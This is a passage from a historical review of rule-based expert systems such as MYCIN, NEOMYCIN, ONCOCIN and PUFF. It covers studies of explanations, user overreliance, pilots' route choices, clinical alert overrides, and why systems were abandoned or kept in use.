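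In NEOMYCIN, which they described in 1981, Clancey and Reed Letsinger supplied the missing strategy by taking the diagnostic procedure out of MYCIN's medical rules and writing it as separate general rules that named no disease. One such rule could direct the program to look for findings that would distinguish between competing explanations. Another part of the knowledge base recorded how the diseases and findings were related. When a user asked why NEOMYCIN had requested information, it could list the hypotheses that the answer would help separate, while MYCIN could only show the rule and goal that needed the answer. NEOMYCIN did much less to explain the physiology behind its medical rules.

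That was closer to the purpose of XPLAIN, which William Swartout described in 1983. He used it to build a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful and dangerous doses are close together. XPLAIN wrote the program from medical facts and general principles of treatment, and recorded how it had done so. If the program asked about calcium in the patient's blood, it could use that record to explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so the dose might have to be lower. Gaines considered these explanations closer to a dialogue with a human expert than a simple trace was.

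Wallis and Shortliffe also built a prototype that could explain its conclusions using causal relations between medical facts. In all three designs, somebody had to supply knowledge beyond what the program needed to give advice. This required more interviews with experts and more maintenance, and an outdated reason could go unnoticed as long as the advice was right.

Ye and Johnson (1995) gave the best direct evidence that users noticed the difference between types of explanation. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, 20 practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for auditing, which could explain its advice with a trace of its rules, a justification for them or an account of its strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification changed the auditors' attitudes most. This supports Clancey's criticism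 of the trace, but a sample of 20 gives little information about the size of the difference, and the auditors were judging a demonstration rather than signing off accounts.

### When an explanation supports a mistake

Ye and Johnson measured users' acceptance of advice, which is a benefit only if the advice is good. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people work with an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct.

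The harm from this is easy to exaggerate. Take the user who is right 70 per cent of the time and a system that is right 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors and no time lost in rejecting advice. Suppose that without explanations the user accepts 60 per cent of right advice and 40 per cent of wrong advice, and that explanations add 20 percentage points to both. The user is no better at telling good advice from bad, yet overall accuracy rises from about 79 to 81 per cent. In this model, the change is simply

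change in accuracy = (added acceptance) × (system's accuracy - user's accuracy)

which here is 0.2 × (0.8 - 0.7) = 0.02. With a system that was right only 60 per cent of the time, the same explanations would lower accuracy by two points. So an explanation that merely persuades is useful when the system is better than its user, and harmful when it is worse. The average also hides a change in the kind of mistake. With the better system, the user would accept wrong advice in 12 cases out of 100 instead of 8, and some of those might be much more serious than the ones avoided.

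*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI system's help. Explanations reduced acceptance of wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation made checking the answer much easier. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If so, Dijkstra's 36 subjects may have judged that studying the advice was not worth the effort.

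Mazes are a favourable case for explanations because anyone can see whether a highlighted path hits a wall. A printed rule about meningitis gives a general physician much less to check. The physician can confirm that the patient has the findings the rule mentions, which would expose a misunderstood question or a mistyped answer. But judging whether those findings suggest *E. coli* takes a specialist, and the physician consulted the program because none was available. An explanation is probably safest for this user when it gives a fact about the patient that the physician can verify, or warns that the program has not considered something.

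Explanations can also change what users believe about the subject. Bauer et al. (2023), in *The Impact of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on Users' Information Processing*, compared people who decided alone with people who received unexplained or explained predictions. Lay people played an investment game, and property professionals estimated listing prices for real German flats. The explanations changed how both groups weighed the available information and led them to adjust their understanding of the problem. This trains users when the system is right, but if the system has a consistent error, users may start to share it, which makes them less valuable as a second opinion.

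Researchers therefore need to measure understanding separately from satisfaction. *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?* (Hein, Ullrich and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 293 people that compared text and graphics as ways of showing how a weather app and a sleep tracker work. The experiment measured both how accurately people understood the apps and how satisfied they were with the explanation. The 1981 survey had asked only about people's desire for explanations.

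### Weather forecasters and machine-learned guidance

Stanford's physicians answered largely in the abstract, but professional forecasters now face the same question in practice. Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2024) interviewed 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023 for *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use in Operational Forecasting*. Most were tentatively open to machine learning. Labelling a product as AI or machine learning did not lower their opinion of it, and it made some of them more excited. Dijkstra's subjects had also been favourably impressed by a computer label, but the forecasters were commenting on products, not deciding whether to accept wrong advice.

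One worry was that the new methods might replace forecasters or remove them from the process. The physicians of 1980 had mostly dismissed the same worry about specialists. Forecasters had more reason to take it seriously, because computer models already did much of their prediction, while the physicians had seen no program do as large a share of their work.

For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 forecasters, each about either a product that used a random forest to predict severe hail or one that used a neural network to predict what form storms would take. They asked how the method, its training data, its inputs, its performance and its developers affected the forecasters' judgement of the guidance. The forecasters decided whether the guidance was trustworthy over time rather than at first sight.

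This is the older finding that recurs most clearly. In the pasteurisation plant, too, trust depended on perceived competence, and earlier faults continued to affect it. Forecasters are well placed to develop trust in this way because they see by evening how the weather turned out. They can also learn the conditions in which a product tends to fail. Lehner and Zirk found this knowledge useful, and a single accuracy figure cannot provide it.

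The interviews share the main weakness of the 1981 survey, since forecasters described how they decide but the researchers did not record which forecasts they changed. They also took place before the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned global model operationally in February 2025. Forecasters who now see such guidance every day have far more experience with it and may have a different opinion of it. Researchers could run a better test by saving each forecaster's own forecast before the guidance appears and the final forecast afterwards, then scoring both against the weather. Over a season, this would show how often forecasters dropped a good forecast for bad guidance and how often they replaced a bad forecast with good guidance.

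## Observation of operators at work

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to mention. An observer can also see misread instructions and repeated tests. For *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) watched technicians of varying experience use an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program chose each test, the technician carried it out and entered the result, and in the end the program named the fault.

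The designers had assumed that a session would run smoothly along this path. Real sessions often left it, for several reasons:

- The fault lay outside the program's knowledge.
- The equipment was in some special condition that the program did not allow for.
- The instructions left out details that the technician needed.
- Someone made a mistake and had to get the session back on course.

Only the technician could supply the knowledge and initiative needed to get past any of these obstacles. In an invented example, the program requests the voltage at a connector without specifying whether the motor should be running. A technician who guesses wrong will enter an accurate reading taken with the motor in the wrong state, and the program will base all its later tests on that reading.

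Technicians who simply followed instructions spent more time on unproductive lines of inquiry and reached more dead ends. Those who took an active part did better, using what they knew about the device to judge whether a request made sense and to work out what to do when it didn't.

MYCIN's meningitis study used prepared patient summaries, so it could not have revealed any of this. A diagnostic program could do very well in such a test and still leave a technician at a machine unsure what to do next.

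The study is weaker as evidence about how to train people. Technicians who understand the equipment are better able to take an active part, so their knowledge may explain both their behaviour and their success. A novice told to question the program might only ask bad questions. The study also covered a small group using one program, and at least one observer already had a firm opinion about what was wrong with such programs.

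### The person as data gatherer and safety net

Two years earlier Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, had described a hypothetical computer consultant that works much as MYCIN did. Its designers concentrate on building a machine that is usually right. They leave the user to supply it with information about the world and carry out its decisions, in effect using the person as an interface between the machine and its surroundings.

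The designers also expect the user to reject the machine's bad answers, but noticing a bad answer requires a view of the problem, and the session does nothing to help the user develop one. A user who only gathers data can answer 40 separate questions without forming any such view.

Woods thought such users could face a double bind, with responsibility for the outcome but little real authority over it. Their only options are to accept the answer or reject it. Some will find reasons to reject every answer, while others will never override the machine because a mistake made against its advice would be too hard to defend. A doctor who refers a patient to a specialist normally hands over responsibility along with the decision, but a user cannot hand over responsibility to a program.

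One of his examples is a circuit designer's complaint about layout software. The program tries to do the whole layout itself, but leaves five wires unconnected for the engineer to fix. Because the engineer does not know why the program put anything where it did, he has to think through the whole layout from the beginning, so the program saves him very little work even though it has completed most of the layout.

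Developers of medical systems tended to treat accuracy and acceptance as separate problems. In the MYCIN team's nine stages, for example, the test of the program's advice came before the test of whether users would accept it. Woods argued that when users reject a program, the cause is very often the way it divides the work. He quoted two developers who proposed letting physicians enter the facts they considered important even if the program would not use them. That might make a physician feel better about the consultation, but it would mislead him about what the program had taken into account.

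The question-and-answer design is reasonable if most problems stay within the program's competence and most instructions are clear. A technician alone at a remote site may know too little to do anything except follow instructions, and, as the arithmetic in the previous section showed, a user who cannot tell good advice from bad does best to follow the better adviser every time. However, the technicians' sessions suggest that the two conditions do not hold.

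Woods preferred to treat a program's output as evidence for the user to weigh. He drew partly on Alty and Coombs's research on people getting advice from human experts. In the unsatisfactory encounters, much as in MYCIN's consultations, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution with little explanation.

A program can support a person's own reasoning in at least two ways. It can work out the consequences of a plan the person proposes, or it can act as a critic and flag apparent mistakes. Researchers tested a version of each with professionals.

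### Thirty pilots and a storm

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots the task of rerouting a flight around bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers assigned ten of them at random to each of three versions of the same planning software:

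- **Sketching only.** The pilot drew a route on a map, one leg at a time, and the computer calculated its fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **Suggestions on request.** The pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route that met them.
- **Automatic suggestion.** The computer proposed a route as soon as the problem appeared. The pilot could still use the other tools.

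The software was a route optimiser rather than a set of if-then rules, but it was brittle in the way rule-based systems are. It did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast, so it could recommend a route that was safe only if the storms moved exactly as forecast, and it gave no warning that it had reached the limit of its competence.

Each pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order while talking aloud. The table gives the number of pilots out of ten.

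| What the pilots did | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: worked out routes both north and south of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: worked out routes both north and south of the storm | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
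| Case 4: chose the northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the first case, every route the pilots chose was reasonable, but six of the ten who sketched stayed further from the storm than the computer's route. Their remarks show why. To draw a northern route, they had to decide where to turn after a particular waypoint, so they enlarged the map around it. They then saw that the shorter leg ran close to the storm and began to wonder what would happen if the storm moved. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it was fine.

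The designers had predicted in general terms that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they had not foreseen that the first case would show this effect.

In the second case, the computer helped. A storm blocked the way from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois. The gap to the south looked easier, but because of headwinds there and tailwinds in the north, a southern route took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel. Four of the pilots who sketched went south, three of them without looking at the wind display. Nine of the ten who could request a suggestion went north, as did all ten who received one automatically.

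Layton and colleagues built the third case to expose the program's weakness. Thunderstorms were scattered along the way from Cheyenne to San Antonio, and the program automatically suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have grown together. A western route was safer. Four of the ten pilots who received the suggestion took the eastern route, compared with one of the ten who sketched their own.

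It would be easy to say that the four trusted the computer too much and stopped thinking, but the records do not support that. Nine of the ten pilots in that group worked out at least one alternative, which is more than in either of the other groups. Several followed the same steps:

1. They noted the computer's eastern route.
2. They produced a western route, by sketching it or by changing the limits.
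3. They saw that the western route had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third, and rejected it for that reason alone.
4. They had no other candidate, so they went back to the eastern route without examining its storms as closely.

One pilot who accepted the computer's suggestion said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. He had treated the suggestion as the default and applied a strict standard only to the alternative. A log of accepted and rejected advice would have recorded his decision as simple agreement.

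The difference between four pilots and one is less well supported than the account of how it came about. The paper reports no significance test for it, and with ten pilots in each group, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 30 per cent of the time if the two designs had the same effect. The paper's closing remark that a design could induce 40 per cent of pilots to choose a poor plan is also too strong, because one pilot in ten chose that plan without any suggestion. The statistical evidence is stronger in the first case, where the designs clearly changed what pilots chose (p < 0.004), but nobody chose badly in that case.

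The fixed order of the cases also matters, because by the third case the pilots with automatic suggestions had already received two sound ones and had some reason to expect another. This is fairly close to real use, in which people usually come to trust a program somewhat before it fails. But it means the experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing a suggestion first from the effect of having recently seen good ones.

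Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, reported on 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. They concluded that a recommendation made early in a person's analysis can affect the final choice by changing how that person assesses the situation, before they have considered whether to accept the advice.

Having pilots do more of the work themselves did not reliably protect them from poor routes. The pilot who sketched the poor eastern route chose one waypoint at a time, each further from the nearest storm, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. Another went all the way around the storms and used 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western route required. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at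 the weather to choose between them. They warned that pilots might then consider only those routes and miss a better one.

### A critic in the blood bank

A critic does not give the user a default answer, because it responds only after the user has done something. The best-known test of this approach was in blood banking. Before a transfusion, a technologist may have to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood so that the laboratory can choose donated blood that the patient will not react to. The technologist tests the patient's serum against a panel of red cells with known characteristics and uses the pattern of reactions to rule antibodies in or out. Several antibodies can be present at once and one can hide another, so a technologist can easily rule one out too soon.

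The Antibody Identification Assistant, or AIDA, was an expert system that let technologists work through antibody identification problems on screen. Its critic compared their steps with the system's rules and commented when they appeared to make an error. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who had the critic with a group who had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic had a significantly lower rate of misdiagnosis (p < 0.000005).

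A result that strong is very unlikely to be due to chance, though a p-value does not measure how many diagnoses the critic saved. Because the control group had no help at all, the experiment shows only that a critic is better than nothing. What matters most for Woods's argument is whether criticising is better than answering, and testing that would take a third group that received automatic answers from the same knowledge base. *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, from the same research programme, documents the errors that technologists make in identifying antibodies and evaluates alternative expert systems meant to reduce them.

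There is still good reason to expect a critic to cope better with cases outside its knowledge. If the program does not know about an unusual antibody, a technologist who has already worked through the reactions may notice that its comment does not fit their analysis, whereas one who receives a finished answer has nothing to compare it with.

The critic also has drawbacks that the flight planner did not. It saves no labour, since the technologist still does the whole analysis. It needs a user who can propose something worth criticising, which rules out the general physician who consulted MYCIN because he did not know where to start. It also has to interrupt at the right moment about the right things, or people will stop reading its comments.

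Philip Smith worked on both the flight planner and AIDA, and in each case the researchers were testing software they had helped design. They did report results that were awkward for them, including the poor routes that pilots found without help from the computer. Both studies also used cases that the researchers had prepared. A blood-bank technologist on a night shift has other samples waiting and a telephone ringing, which may affect how carefully he reads a comment on the screen.

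### Mission control and a nuclear emergency adviser

Pilots and technologists cannot do any damage in an experiment. Control room operators need some assurance about a new program before they use it in a real emergency, and they cannot wait to get that assurance from many real emergencies.

In *Expert Systems*, a paper about possible uses on NASA's planned space station, Buchanan observed that organisations were then using expert systems more as "intelligent assistants" than as replacements for experts. NASA introduced them into Space Shuttle mission control as assistants. From the Shuttle's return to flight in September 1988, the controllers responsible for communications with the spacecraft had an expert system that monitored telemetry (the measurements the Shuttle sent to the ground) and reported faults. It was part of the Real-Time Data System, a project whose software ran on ordinary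 workstations at the controllers' consoles. The older displays, driven by a mainframe, stayed in place beside it.

The arrangement corrected half of the fault that Woods had described. The program got its data directly from the telemetry, so nobody had to answer its questions. The controllers were still responsible for catching its mistakes, but they could check it against the old displays, which they had years of practice reading. They had also written much of the program's knowledge, so they had a better idea than most users of what knowledge it lacked.

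Running the workstation alongside the mainframe is a good way to find a program that raises false alarms or misses faults that the controllers can see, but a poor way to find errors that both systems share. A failed sensor on the Shuttle would have sent the same bad reading to both, so agreement between the two screens would not have shown that the reading was correct. A flight with few faults also provides very little evidence about how a program handles them. Training simulations can supply many faults, but only the kinds that the trainers have thought of, and the people who write the rules have probably thought of the same ones.

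The nuclear industry's REALM (Reactor Emergency Action Level Monitor) had a narrower task, which was to help plant staff classify emergencies. American nuclear plants sort emergencies into four classes, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency", and the class determines whom the plant must notify and what protective steps follow. During an accident, staff must choose the class using readings from many instruments at once. The Electric Power Research Institute sponsored REALM, and the system's developers worked with the Indian Point 2 plant near New York.

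REALM had two kinds of rules. Some started from an identified event, such as a broken pipe. Others started from symptoms, such as a combination of pressure and radiation readings, for use when nobody yet knew what had happened. The symptom-based rules went further than the plant's written criteria, because those criteria were least helpful in confusing accidents.

The most valuable part of REALM, its ability to go beyond the written criteria, was the hardest to check. Operators can run a scripted drill to see whether the program gives the required class when the criteria are clear. Beyond those criteria there is no agreed answer, so the check depends on whether experienced staff find the program's classification convincing. They would be judging it in a calm room and would know how the accident ends, unlike staff in a real emergency.

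Both cases are evidence that operators were willing to have an expert system in the room when they kept their existing sources of information. Neither case shows how often the systems were right in use, because serious faults were rare and most of the people who reported on the systems had built them.

### Doctors who override alerts

The rule-based advice people encounter most often today comes from critics, systems that check a user's own decision. For example, a doctor enters a prescription into a hospital record system, and the system displays an alert if the order breaks a rule about allergies, kidney function or drug combinations. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. Because the software logs every alert and response, researchers can observe thousands of doctors without watching them in person.

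Doctors override a large share of these alerts. An override can mean that the doctor ignored a real danger or that the alert was wrong for the patient. The log entry looks the same in both cases, so someone has to read the patient's record to tell which happened.

In a study published in 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues examined how often doctors treating outpatients in Massachusetts overrode alerts, and whether the overrides were appropriate. Doctors overrode just over half of roughly 157,000 alerts, and the reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate. Doctors overrode warnings about allergies and recommendations about kidney function at almost the same rate, 77 and 78 per cent, but the reviewers considered 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12 per cent of the kidney ones. The logs alone would not have shown this difference.

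Doctors wrongly dismissed about six of every hundred allergy alerts and about 69 of every hundred kidney-function alerts. The allergy alerts mostly wasted their time, because a record may list an upset stomach as an allergy, for instance, or the patient may have taken the drug safely for years. The kidney-function alerts were mostly right, and when doctors dismissed them, patients whose kidneys clear a drug slowly may have received too much of it. A hospital that switched off both kinds of alert because of the override rate would have removed useful kidney-function warnings along with the unhelpful allergy ones.

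In 2018 Adrian Wong and colleagues reported a similar review in intensive care. They judged about four in five overrides appropriate, and found actual or potential harm from drugs about six times as often after the inappropriate ones. This difference supports the reviewers' judgments, though some of it may come from the patients, since those with failing kidneys or many prescriptions are more likely to be harmed whatever the doctor does.

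These judgements depend on expert opinion, so they raise the same difficulties that MYCIN's evaluators had already met. A reviewer also has time to read the whole record and knows that it contains a question to answer, while the doctor had only a few seconds, with a patient in the room.

People learn to dismiss an alert that is usually wrong, and designers can cause this without making the rules any less accurate. Woods used two quantities from signal detection theory to describe the task of judging a machine's output. Sensitivity is how well a person or machine tells a real problem from a harmless case, and the criterion is how much evidence either needs before reporting a problem. He reported that the value of a machine's warning to its user falls quickly if the criterion is badly set, even if the machine's sensitivity is good.

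Suppose 50 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and a designer can set the same checks to be balanced or cautious. The figures are invented, and both settings have the same sensitivity.

| Setting | Dangerous orders caught (of 50) | False alerts (of 950 safe orders) | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 42 | 151 | 22% |
| Cautious | 49 | 475 | 9% |

The cautious setting catches seven more dangerous orders than the balanced one but produces 324 more false alerts. A designer who thinks only about the program will probably choose the cautious setting, since a missed danger looks worse than an unnecessary warning. But if doctors heed nine in ten of the true warnings under the balanced setting and only seven in ten under the cautious one, they will stop fewer dangerous orders with the cautious setting, about 34 compared with 38. Only a study of how doctors respond can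 show whether their attention falls that much.

Even a careful count of justified and unjustified overrides can miss some of an alert's effects. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that researchers who judge clinical decision support by trust, reliance, acceptance or task performance overlook other kinds of value to clinicians. The paper is about AI-based tools, but its argument also applies to rule-based alerts. A doctor who sees a warning about kidney function may override it, order a blood test and lower the dose the next morning. The log records a rejected alert, even though the alert influenced the treatment. *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* similarly calls for evaluation within realistic workflows, while developers can still change the design. For alerts, evaluators could start with the orders a doctor places in the day after an override, which most hospitals already have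 on record.

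## Follow-up of systems that were abandoned or kept

Alert logs cover systems that hospitals still run. Finding out why an expert system went out of use requires asking people years later, which few researchers did. The main exception, Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995), followed up commercial systems from the early and mid-1980s.

### How many systems lasted

Gill started from a 1987 catalogue of commercial applications. He located an important subset of the systems through a telephone survey and gathered detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, most of them fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

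If the losses were steady, about a fifth of the remaining systems disappeared each year (0.8⁵ is 0.33). Companies also replace ordinary programs, so judging this rate fairly would require the survival rate of conventional business software from the same years. The share of all expert systems that survived was probably lower than a third, because a system had to be fairly well advanced to be listed in a catalogue.

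According to Gill, technical and economic failure did not explain the short lives of many of these systems. Managerial problems seemed to matter most:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The change from development to maintenance went badly.
- The organisation's priorities shifted.

These causes are harder to separate from technical ones than the list suggests. A program that other people can understand may stay in use after its developer leaves. XCON's new maintainers needed about a year and a lot of outside help before they could manage its rules. A smaller company in that position might have let the system fall out of use and blamed the loss of its developer, when much of the reason was that the rules were hard to understand.

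People who lived through the period also disagree about the causes. *AI memories*, written by an analyst who worked with the vendors in the 1980s, blames the technology for the industry's failure. It says that rules were hard to debug and maintain, that the programs could not use large amounts of data, and that the approach assumed the rules already existed in experts' heads. Both accounts could be right, since Gill asked about individual systems and the analyst wrote about an industry. But both depend on memory, and a manager who had championed a system would find it easier to recall that priorities had changed than that the advice was poor. Usage logs and fault reports from the last months of each system would be better evidence.

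One case supports Gill's view that good results were not enough to keep a system in use. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder et al., 2002) describes a system that helped a group of staff with product packaging. It fell into disuse despite clear benefits, and the group went back to its old way of working.

That return to the old process shows that the group still had the problem the system was meant to solve. Other systems fall out of use because the problem no longer exists. If a steelworks scraps a furnace, for example, it no longer needs the program that diagnosed the furnace's faults. A survey that records only whether systems are running would list that program with the failures. Researchers doing a follow-up should therefore find out whether anyone still does the task and, if so, how.

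### What the published counts leave out

Most other counts of expert systems give little information about whether the systems stayed in use. Buchanan listed about sixty in field test or routine use in 1986. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* searched publications and found records of 440 in use. People usually write about a system when it is new and seldom publish a second paper when they stop using it, so some of the 440 may have stopped running by 1993.

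Successful systems are also more likely to be written up than failed ones. As an invented example, suppose 30 of every 100 systems succeed, and developers write up 60 per cent of the successes but only 10 per cent of the failures. The literature would then contain 18 successes and 7 failures, a success rate of 72 per cent, when the real rate is 30 per cent.

Similarly, Cutter Information Corp.'s annual trade review, *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), relied on vendors' accounts of their sales, customers and applications, and on conversations with selected companies that used the systems. It describes this method as "less than scientific". Forecasts were also poor, and Gill notes that a market predicted to be worth $4 billion turned out to be an order of magnitude smaller.

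The famous early systems were less widely used than their reputation suggests. *A Natural History of Expert Systems* (1989) observed that four of the six systems it named had reached only the prototype stage.

### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN's developers intended from the start to test the program on hospital wards but never did, although it had done as well as specialists in the blinded meningitis study. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their book on the project, records that they retired the infectious-disease knowledge base in 1978.

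*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives the reasons, some of which had little to do with the program's design. Stanton Axline and Victor Yu, the physicians who had supplied much of its knowledge, were both leaving Stanford just when the program needed rules for other infections. Funding for more rules was hard to get once the program was large and competent. The computer scientists had also found weaknesses in its design that they preferred to work on in a new system.

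The developers thought they could have overcome these obstacles, since MYCIN was working and a clinical test would have taken fairly little extra effort. They did not go ahead because consulting the program was too cumbersome. A physician considering an antibiotic would have had to find a free terminal, log on and answer a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. The team considered linking the machines but lacked the resources, and MYCIN ran on a research computer that could not offer a reliable service anyway. When that computer was busy, the program paused between questions, and a consultation could take between 30 minutes and an hour. Moving MYCIN to its own machine was unrealistic because the program was too big for the available hardware.

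The developers also doubted that doctors felt any need for help. Their own research had shown that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, but most seemed satisfied with their choices.

This account is frank, but it is a prediction, because no ward physician had the chance to reject MYCIN. The developers were probably right that doctors would have found an hour at a terminal intolerable, but a short trial could have shown whether they would accept it for the few patients who really puzzled them.

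Legal liability alone cannot have kept MYCIN out of clinical use, because other medical expert systems went into use in California within a few years under the same unsettled law. Nobody knew how a court would divide the blame between a physician, a hospital and the people who wrote a rule. Later writers often add liability to the reasons MYCIN was not used, but its developers did not list it among theirs, and MYCIN was never used to treat a patient whose case could have tested the law.

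An article quoted in the blog post *real doctoring more about perception* (2017) argues that if typing was the obstacle, MYCIN's absence from hospitals is hard to explain now that programs can read electronic records automatically. Part of the explanation is that MYCIN's knowledge of drugs was badly out of date within five years of 1978, because a new generation of cephalosporins had changed the treatment of several common infections. The rest comes from the history of systems that got their data more easily.

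The MYCIN project met one of its two sets of goals, which was to find out whether simple rules could support expert-level reasoning. The team found that they could, at least for the problems it tried, and reused the engine in EMYCIN. A survey of systems in use would still have counted MYCIN as abandoned.

### Three systems that doctors did use

The same Stanford group designed ONCOCIN, the chemotherapy adviser, to avoid the problems that had deterred it from testing MYCIN. Design began in July 1979 with a study of how information moved through the cancer clinic. Programmers showed mock-ups to people with little computer experience, then revised the mock-ups and showed them again until everyone was satisfied. The system went into limited use in May 1981.

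Physicians in the clinic already filled in a paper flow sheet at each visit. ONCOCIN displayed the same form on a screen. Physicians needed half an hour of training to use the system and five to seven minutes to complete the form. They could enter items in any order and leave all of them blank except the white cell count, the platelet count and any recent radiation treatment. While the physician typed, a separate program worked out the treatment, so the recommendation was usually ready when the form was finished. The physician could accept or change it, and a printer produced the progress notes.

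PUFF, which interpreted lung-function tests, was built with EMYCIN and entered service at a San Francisco hospital. Janice Aikins and colleagues described it in 1983. The program turned the measurements into a draft report, which a lung specialist read and signed. The specialists signed about 85 per cent of the reports without changes. Most of the changes to the rest added a comparison with the patient's earlier tests, which PUFF could not make. As with MYCIN, the experts whose knowledge the program contained agreed with it most. In a formal comparison, its diagnoses matched those of the specialist who had supplied its rules in 96 per cent of cases and an outside specialist's in 89 per cent. The two specialists agreed with each other in 92 per cent.

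The HELP system at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City was both the hospital's record system and a source of advice, so new laboratory results could trigger its rules without anyone asking for a consultation. In the 1990s, a HELP program recommended antibiotics in an intensive care unit, a task close to MYCIN's. In a 1998 report, Scott Evans and colleagues compared 545 patients treated during the year the program was in use with 1,136 from the two years before. Orders for drugs that did not match the bacteria's known sensitivities fell from 206 to 12, or from about 18 per hundred patients to 2. Harmful reactions to the drugs fell from 28 to 4.

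| | Where the facts came from | What the doctor had to do | Which cases reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | The doctor's typed answers | Log on and answer questions for up to an hour | Any that a doctor thought suitable |
| ONCOCIN | An on-screen copy of the usual form | Spend 5 to 7 minutes on the form | Patients on a protocol it knew |
| PUFF | Mostly the test instruments | Read and sign a draft report | Patients sent for lung tests |
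| HELP's antibiotic program | The hospital record | Read a recommendation | Patients in one intensive care unit |

HELP provides the best answer to the objection about typing. Once the data were already in the computer, doctors used a program that chose antibiotics, and their patients seem to have benefited. However, the evaluation compared different years, so other changes in the unit could account for some of the improvement, and the hospital was evaluating its own system.

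The table also doesn't show that other systems with the same features would last, since any three systems that lasted for a while are likely to have something in common. All three also had enthusiastic developers close at hand, and Gill's survey suggests that this advantage is temporary. PEIRS received its data automatically and had a pathologist maintaining its rules, but it still stopped when the hospital changed its information system.

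### Brittleness

The last column of the table matters because a rule-based system is brittle. It can fail abruptly on a case outside its knowledge base, and its output gives the user no sign of the failure.

In 1984, the AI researcher John McCarthy reported that MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would presumably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died first from the dehydration cholera causes. MYCIN had no rules about replacing fluids, while a physician, McCarthy noted, would know to treat the diarrhoea as well.

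Douglas Lenat, an artificial intelligence researcher, liked to tell anecdotes about a skin-disease program that diagnosed measles in a rusty car and a loan program that approved a teenager who claimed twenty years in the same job. A reader's comment on *AI memories*, also anecdotal, recalls expert systems from the mid-1990s that diagnosed faults in computer networks. The commenter, who had worked for a competitor, wrote that these systems "didn't know what they didn't know" and gave absurd answers to problems slightly outside their rules.

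INTERNIST-1's knowledge base lacked a major diagnosis in more than half of the published cases its developers examined, which gives a better idea of how often the problem could arise. The cases were unusually hard, but they came from real patients and nobody had devised them to make the program fail.

Certainty factors don't protect against cases the rules weren't written for. Suppose a rule says that reddish-brown spots on the surface suggest measles, with a factor of 0.7. For a child with spots, the rule contributes 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. For a rusty car, a user who truthfully reports the spots gets the same result. The factor measures how strongly the rule's conditions support its conclusion, assuming the case is one the rule was written for. A disease missing from the system's list will also produce a confident wrong answer if it causes the same symptoms as a listed one. MYCIN listed 120 organisms,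 but only 25 had rules linking them explicitly to evidence.

Sometimes the user can tell that a case is beyond the system's knowledge. If no rule succeeds, the user sees that the system has no recommendation. INTERNIST-1 also deducted points for findings that a diagnosis left unexplained, so a large deduction could have served as a warning. Developers can also add rules that reject unsuitable cases, such as one that compares an applicant's age with the years in the job. But someone has to think of each rule beforehand, and brittleness is a problem mainly because of cases that nobody anticipated.

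In *An Analysis of the Distinction Between Deep and Shallow Expert Systems*, Karp and Wilkins (1989) argued that the evidence against first-generation systems such as MYCIN pointed to a general lack of knowledge and did not show that rules were at fault. Critics had often blamed the rules, saying that these systems used "shallow" methods and so could never handle novel problems, or have their performance decline gradually as cases became harder. If Karp and Wilkins were right, adding enough knowledge should help.

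### Lenat's store of common sense

In 1984 Lenat began CYC, a very large project in Austin, Texas, to write down the everyday knowledge that people leave unstated, such as that cars are not alive and that children do not have twenty-year careers. Future expert systems were meant to share this knowledge. When a program's specialised rules did not fit a case, it would fall back on more general knowledge or look for an analogy in a distant subject. People would enter knowledge by hand until the program had enough to learn more by reading.

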